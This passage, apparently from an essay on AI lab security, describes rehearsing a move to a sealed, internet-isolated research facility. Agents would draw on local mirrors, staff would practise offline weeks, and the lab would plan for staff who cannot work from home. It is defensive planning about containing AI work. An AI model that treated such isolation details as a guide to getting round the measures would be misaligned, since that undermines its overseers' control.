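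The company can do most of that rehearsal while the connection is still up. Agents would try the mirrors and the stored library first and go to the internet only when those failed, and staff would add whatever was missing. The research would hardly slow down. Every few weeks, the company could unplug the cable, first for a weekend and later for a full week, to find problems that the logs don't show.

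Rehearsal also gives people time to find better solutions. If staff discover two years early that they can't work from home, the company can try opening a second secure office near where many of them live. If this only comes up during a security emergency, the company will probably just ban home working and lose some of the people it needs to run the sealed facility.
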